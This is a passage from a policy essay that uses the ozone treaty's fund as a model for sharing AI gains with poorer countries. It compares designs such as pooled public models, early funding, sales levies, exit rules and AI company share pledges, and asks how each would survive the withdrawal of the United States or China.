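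Substitutes also turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, had opposed limits for years but began to support them once it had alternatives to sell, and a ban on CFCs created a market for those alternatives. The world has since phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol originally covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

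The Multilateral Fund has spent well over $4 billion since 1991, and donors agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The American share is 22%, or at most about $71 million a year. The United States kept paying during Trump's first term, and the fund isn't among the 66 bodies he ordered the government to leave in 2026. But American payments have usually come from an account for contributions to international programmes, and Congress cancelled that account's $437 million for 2025 when it cut other foreign aid, so the most recent payments are in doubt.

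In 2022 the US Senate also approved the ozone agreement's Kigali Amendment, which limits a later group of coolants that warm the climate, by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they made the replacements. Before approving it, the senators voted without opposition for a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country. China has been the Multilateral Fund's largest recipient, so this was much the same complaint that the Senate had made about the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997, but this time the senators approved the amendment anyway.

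### The four bargains side by side

The ozone agreement gave the countries that funded it a large return, penalised countries that stayed out and made contributions mandatory. The other agreements had at most some of these features.

| Bargain | What the payer got back | What outsiders lost | Was payment owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology for inspections | Fewer nuclear-armed states, and reactor sales | Most nuclear trade, though India won an exemption | Yes for inspections, no for technical help |
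| COVAX | A share in a faster end to the pandemic, and goodwill | A backup supply that rich countries hardly needed | No |
| Green Climate Fund | A small part of the benefit of slower warming | A seat on the board | No |
| Ozone fund | Much less skin cancer, and a market for substitutes | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Yes |

The climate fund needed more than a compulsory scale of payments. Governments may have accepted one for the ozone layer because the cost was small and the return was huge. If negotiators had insisted on the same terms for climate finance, the United States would probably have stayed out, and the fund would have lost even the $2 billion it did receive. Barrett's work on treaties also suggests that a duty to pay achieves little when a state would rather leave. The size of the return seems to matter most, followed by what states lose by staying out.

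American negotiators knew in 1990 that the ozone bargain was unusual. President George H. W. Bush's administration at first opposed any new money for the fund. It agreed after the other members accepted a clause stating that the arrangement set no precedent for other environmental problems.

### How far AI resembles the ozone case

AI has some of the features that made the ozone agreement work. A few companies make most of the advanced chips and models, as a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, so governments know whom they would have to regulate. Countries also depend on trade for AI chips and services, so members of an agreement could withhold these from outsiders. If a fund paid the extra cost of running AI securely, donors would get some protection from accidents and attacks abroad, much as they got protection from ultraviolet light when they paid to convert Indian refrigerator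 factories.

The cost would also be bearable. The Global Fund for AI's $3 billion target is more than half of what the ozone fund has spent in 35 years, but tiny compared with the revenue of the companies involved.

The benefit to the countries that pay is much harder to establish for AI. By the late 1980s scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer and could estimate how many cases of skin cancer a cut in CFCs would prevent. Nobody can say how many AI accidents $1 billion of training and computing in poorer countries would prevent, and some of that spending might make accidents more likely by giving more people powerful tools. Most of what the Global Fund would pay for, such as university courses and small computing clusters, would help the recipients a lot but do little to protect the donors.

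Poorer countries also had a stronger bargaining position over ozone than they have over AI. China and India could have wrecked the ozone agreement with ordinary factories they knew how to build. Few countries could build a dangerous frontier model, so a threat to do so would not persuade anyone to pay. Poorer countries can offer data and customers instead, but companies have already taken much of the data, and as the American sample agreements show, a rich country can often get what it wants from poorer ones by dealing with each separately.

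Trade limits would also work differently for AI. The United States and most of the world's other rich markets belonged to the ozone agreement, and countries outside it needed to sell to them. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out the country that makes the leading models and designs most of the chips. If members closed their markets to American AI, they would lose access to some of the best systems available and risk the kind of retaliation that made Canada drop its digital tax. Chinese open-weight models could replace some of those systems, but not Nvidia's chips.

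AI also has no equivalent of the cheap substitute for CFCs. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and earn money from the replacement, so the ozone agreement turned its main opponent into a supporter. An AI company that gives away access or profits has no replacement product to sell, so it loses money unless the giveaway brings in customers who pay later.

Finally, the ozone fund could finish its work. Once a factory had changed its coolant, it had no reason to change back, so the fund didn't need to pay for it again until governments restricted more chemicals. By contrast, a country that receives computers and training in 2027 will need newer computers and further training a few years later, and its donors will have to decide again whether to pay.

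## Designs that could work without every major power

Several designs could keep some sharing of AI gains going even if the United States joined an arrangement, paid for two years and then left, followed by China. Some never need either country's consent, and others move money or technology out of a donor's reach before the donor can leave.

### Pooling computers and public models

Middle powers, meaning countries with real resources but no frontier AI companies, could build models together and let everyone use them. The best working example is Apertus, a family of models built by Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how laboratories and cloud companies pooled their computing power to offer Apertus free worldwide. The group, which needed no treaty, answers users' questions on machines in Switzerland,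 Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia.

The developers trained the first version on text in more than 1,000 languages. The new version also handles images and speech, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports good results on speech in less widely spoken languages. The developers publish the data and code as well as the weights, so a university in Ghana could study how the model works and adapt it. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose makers publish only the weights, and that the most capable models are proprietary.

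Apertus is tiny by commercial standards. The project was allocated about 9 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) and logged about 2 million for the new version. If an hour costs $3, the whole allocation was worth $27 million. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's contracts, most of them for computing, commit it to paying about $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026. At that rate, it would pay $27 million about every three and a half hours. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also needs computers to serve its customers, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

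A coalition could spend much more. Taylor and Tan propose an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments built up in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. A joint laboratory would carry out the expensive first stage of training and give its models away. Taylor and Tan estimate that the participating laboratories, universities and companies could then move up to 70% of their budgets for that stage to adapting and distributing models. Unlike Airbus, which can sell one aircraft design for decades, the laboratory would earn nothing from its models and would have to replace them every year or so.

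If the United States left in the third year, the published models would still work. The group might lose one of the hosts, Amazon's data centre in Switzerland, and it would need copies of the models somewhere other than Hugging Face, an American company. Replacing the hardware would be harder. Apertus runs on Nvidia chips in Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, as *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains, and new chips might need an American export licence. A Chinese exit would matter less, since Apertus doesn't build on Chinese models.

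Training a new model can be worthwhile even though better Chinese models are already free. A health ministry translating leaflets into Wolof may not need the best model, and engineers learn things from training a model that they wouldn't learn from downloading one. These are good reasons to fund a project that costs tens of millions of dollars, but weaker reasons to fund an Airbus for AI, which would cost billions and might still be a year behind.

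The hosts share the cost of running Apertus, but Switzerland paid much of the cost of building it. *Apertus* (2025) credits a grant from the Swiss supercomputing centre for the first version. Anyone can use the model without contributing, so other governments can leave Switzerland to pay.

### Getting the money in early

An agreement can bar members that leave from taking back money they have already paid. If a $3 billion programme ran for four years and members paid annually on the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would owe $165 million a year and China $150 million. If both left at the start of the third year, the programme would lose $630 million, or 21% of its budget. It would lose nothing if every member had paid its full share at the start.

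The American bill for the first year would then be $660 million, and few legislatures like paying four years' costs at once. Donors would also lose the power to stop paying if somebody misused the money. An independent auditor with the power to halt spending would address that concern fairly well and be safer for the fund than letting each donor halt its own payments. The fund should also keep its money outside the United States so that an American government would find it harder to freeze.

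At Norway's 3% rate, a permanent endowment of $3 billion would provide only $90 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of the 92 vulnerable countries. A fund of this size would do better to collect the money early and spend all of it within a few years.

Company shares could produce much larger sums if the owners gave them away while they were cheap. Giving away 1 per cent of a start-up worth $1 billion costs its owners $10 million. If the company later became worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $10 billion, or perhaps $5 billion if new shares issued to other investors had diluted it.

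The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, shows how large such a stake can get. It valued its holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If it spent 3% of that each year, it would spend about $5 billion annually, more than the whole target of the Global Fund for AI. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it had held its current stake for only two months of that year. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its shares and still choose the company's board.

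An international trust that owned shares like these would keep them if the United States or China left the agreement, although either government could still tax or freeze the holdings in its own companies. A more serious problem is that the shares may already be too expensive. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, so 1% of it now costs about $15 billion. Governments could still ask for shares from younger companies, for example in return for research grants or time on public supercomputers. Most of those companies will fail, so the trust would need stakes in many of them.

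### Charging a levy where AI is sold

A government can tax AI sales within its borders whether or not the producing country agrees. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or $67.2 billion a year at that rate. A group of countries that accounted for 30% of that revenue and charged a 3% levy would collect about $605 million a year. If they paid half into a common fund, the fund would get about $300 million a year from a single company. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, so the sum could be several times larger by the time a treaty took effect.

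If the United States or China left, the fund would lose only the levy that country had been collecting at home. But the levy is vulnerable to retaliation, as Canada found with its digital services tax. Suppose a country buys $1 billion of American AI a year and raises $30 million from the levy, while an American tariff would cost its exporters $400 million. The levy is then worth charging only if the chance of a tariff is below 7.5%.

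A large group is harder to punish, because tariffs on 30 countries would raise the prices of many more goods for American shoppers. But the members that export most to the United States would have a strong reason to drop out, and $605 million would cover only a small part of their losses.

A safer method is to use value-added tax (VAT), which more than 100 countries already charge on digital services from abroad. If a government collects $4 of VAT on a $20 chatbot subscription, it could set aside $1 of that for the common fund. Local and foreign companies pay the same rate, and nobody pays a new tax, so American officials would have much less to object to. But the finance ministry would be giving up money it already collects, much as it does with foreign aid, and a later parliament could take it back. Most business customers reclaim VAT, so the set-aside would come mainly from consumers.

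A levy on sales, like existing digital taxes, would probably raise prices for customers. That seems acceptable in Germany, but in Malawi it would hurt the people the agreement is meant to help, so sales in the poorest countries should be exempt.

### Rules for joining and leaving

Treaty rules don't raise any money, but they affect how much of it survives a departure.

An agreement should not need any particular state's ratification to take effect. Under the UN's scale for dividing costs, all the countries other than the United States and China would owe 58% of a fund's budget. If the treaty required ratification by states owing 60%, those two countries could block it by both refusing. A threshold of 30% would let it take effect without them, even if nearly half of the others, by share of the budget, also stayed out. Basing the threshold on budget shares instead of the number of countries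 also keeps a fund from opening with hardly any contributors.

A long notice period should give the other members time to find replacement money. If members had to give three years' notice, a state that announced its exit in the third year would owe payments until the sixth. But a departing government may refuse to pay, as the United States did when it left the WHO. A deposit is more reliable. If each member of the four-year programme above paid two years' dues in advance and forfeited them on leaving, the American deposit would be $330 million, the amount the programme would otherwise lose.

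Strict exit rules may keep states from joining. If leaving meant forfeiting a $330 million deposit, a president who saw a one-in-three chance that the next one would leave would count joining as an expected loss of $110 million. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2005 that the option to leave can make governments willing to accept deeper commitments. Negotiators could start with a small deposit and raise it once members receive benefits they would lose by leaving.

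The remaining members must control whatever a country would lose by leaving. The trade limits in the ozone agreement worked because outsiders needed to sell to members. An AI agreement could use public purchasing in the same way, by having members' schools, hospitals and ministries buy only from companies that contribute. If the United States left, an American company could keep those customers by paying the contribution itself, which would give it a reason to lobby the US government against leaving. The rule would have to cover local companies too, since many rich countries have promised under WTO rules not to discriminate against each other's suppliers. It could still provoke retaliation, and a ministry would be worse off if the rule kept it from buying the best model.

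To protect recipients, the agreement should also let them keep any equipment and model weights they have received if a supplier's country leaves. It could require online services to continue for two or three years afterward.

### Relying on the companies

Anthropic made the largest new company pledge in October 2026, when it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It committed 5% of its shares, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In November, eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported that the stake could be worth about $70 billion. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the prospectus, found that the company had already transferred 846,840,960 shares to the fund, worth $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83.

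The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by 50%, starting from the offer price. The first step would be at $124.50, and the price would have to be above that on at least 90 of 120 trading days. The fund's share of the company could therefore grow as the company became more valuable, much as payments do under the Windfall Clause, but the board can decline to add anything.

The fund could benefit almost anyone. Anthropic mentions large donations to non-profits and payments to "specific populations", such as workers affected by AI. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It has not reserved anything for other countries or set a minimum for annual spending. If the fund spent 3% of $70 billion each year, that would be $2.1 billion, or 70% of the Global Fund's target. But it could lawfully spend all of that in California, or spend nothing at all.

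The company can also change the terms. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which makes it more flexible but less accountable than a charitable foundation. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund may sell or transfer its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and Zinner's account show that four of the board's seven directors are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust may well restrain a future board that wanted the money back, but a government in Africa or Asia would have no right to sue over the money.

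OpenAI's cap on profits is the best evidence of what can happen to a company's promise. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* says that later investors negotiated their own caps, and cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

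In April 2025, a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including at least three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block OpenAI's restructuring, which would reportedly remove the caps (Weiss, 2026). OpenAI completed the restructuring that October after negotiating with both offices. The foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

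The foundation may be better off if OpenAI does fairly well, since ordinary shares gain value long before any investor reaches a cap. It is probably worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. Suppose an investor put in $1 billion under the original cap and the stake grew to $300 billion. The non-profit would have received $200 billion of that, but now the investor keeps the full $300 billion. The extra shares would make up some of the difference. Still, OpenAI weakened the promise in the case it was written for, before the caps had sent the non-profit any excess profit.

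| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 5%, worth about $70 billion in November 2026 | 26%, worth about $130 billion in October 2025 |
| How it could grow | Up to 2% more for each 50% rise in the share price, if the board agrees | More shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Who decides the spending | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement | The foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's |
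| Set aside for other countries | Nothing | Nothing |

No treaty governs these pledges, so they wouldn't end if the US or China left one. The US government could still influence where the money goes. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, to which several Anthropic founders have close ties. The White House could easily attack a fund that sent most of its money abroad. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by promising a SpaceX share to every American child, but not to children elsewhere. President Trump praised the gift, which is worth about $10.5 billion according to eNCA.

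Anthropic could itself settle most doubts about company pledges. The prospectus allows the fund to give its shares to a third party. If the fund gave a fifth of them to an independent trust for poorer countries, the trust would hold about $14 billion in shares that no later Anthropic board could take back.

### Doing without an agreement

AI may spread well enough on its own to make sharing agreements unnecessary. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. In India, OpenAI's cheaper plan costs about $5 a month, a quarter of the price of its standard plan. Anyone with a good laptop can run the smaller Apertus model for free, and two data-centre chips costing perhaps $60,000 can run the larger one for a whole ministry.

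A supporter of this view could add that subsidies are wasteful while prices are falling. If the price of an AI capability falls by 90% in a year, a fund that waits a year can buy for $300 million what would have cost $3 billion.

Usage data suggest that low prices haven't been enough. World Bank researchers estimated how many internet users in each income group used ChatGPT in 2025.

| Country income group | Share of internet users who used ChatGPT |
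|---|---|
| High | 24% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

The upper-middle figure is low partly because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and the table leaves out rivals such as DeepSeek. The table also leaves out everyone who is offline. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income ones. Together, the two sets of figures imply that about one person in four or five used ChatGPT in high-income countries, and about one in 600 in low-income ones.

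Microsoft's estimates, which cover many AI products, show a smaller gap. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used AI, compared with 14.1% in the global South. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months.

Price is still part of the problem, since a $5-a-month plan costs at least 5% of the average income in a low-income country. But a free model is no use to someone without electricity, so falling prices are a better guide to what to buy than a reason not to share. Chatbot subscriptions will soon be cheaper, but power, cables and teachers won't, so a fund should spend little on subscriptions and more on the rest.

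Relying on openly released models survives a withdrawal better than any other route, because there is no agreement to leave. If the United States cut off its online AI services and China stopped releasing open models, people could still run the models they had already downloaded. However, those models would fall further behind newer ones each year, and nobody would be obliged to supply replacements. Users would also get no share of the profits, and their governments would have nothing to tax when a free model replaced local workers.

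### Ranking the designs

The ranking below is a judgement, and 1 is best in each column. "Delivery" means what a design would probably bring the poorest countries if it got started, and "survival" means how much would be left after both departures.

| Design | What remains if the United States leaves in year three | What remains if China leaves too | Delivery | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or shares secured early | Everything already paid in, if it is out of American reach | The same, apart from any Chinese shares | 1 | 2 |
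| Levies where AI is sold | Income from all other members, if they withstand tariffs | Slightly less income | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | Downloaded models and Chinese services | Downloaded models, ageing | 3 | 1 |
| Middle-power coalition | Its models and existing machines, with new chips in doubt | Much the same | 4 | 3 |
| Company pledges | Whatever the companies choose to give | The same | 5 | 5 |
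| Membership rules alone | Deposits and perhaps a notice period's payments | A little more in deposits | 6 | 6 |

Company pledges involve the most money but rank fifth for delivery, because none of that money has to leave the United States. A pledge made as a fixed transfer to an independent trust would count as shares secured early and could move to the top of the table. Levies would survive better if they relied on VAT, but they would raise less.

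Early money ranks well in both columns but is probably the hardest to obtain, since governments would have to pay before seeing results. A fund that did obtain it could protect itself further by spending it in the right order. It should buy American chips in the first two years and pay for most of the training later, because chips are what a departing United States could most easily deny it. The machines would then all go out of date at about the same time, but the countries using them would still have them if the United States left.
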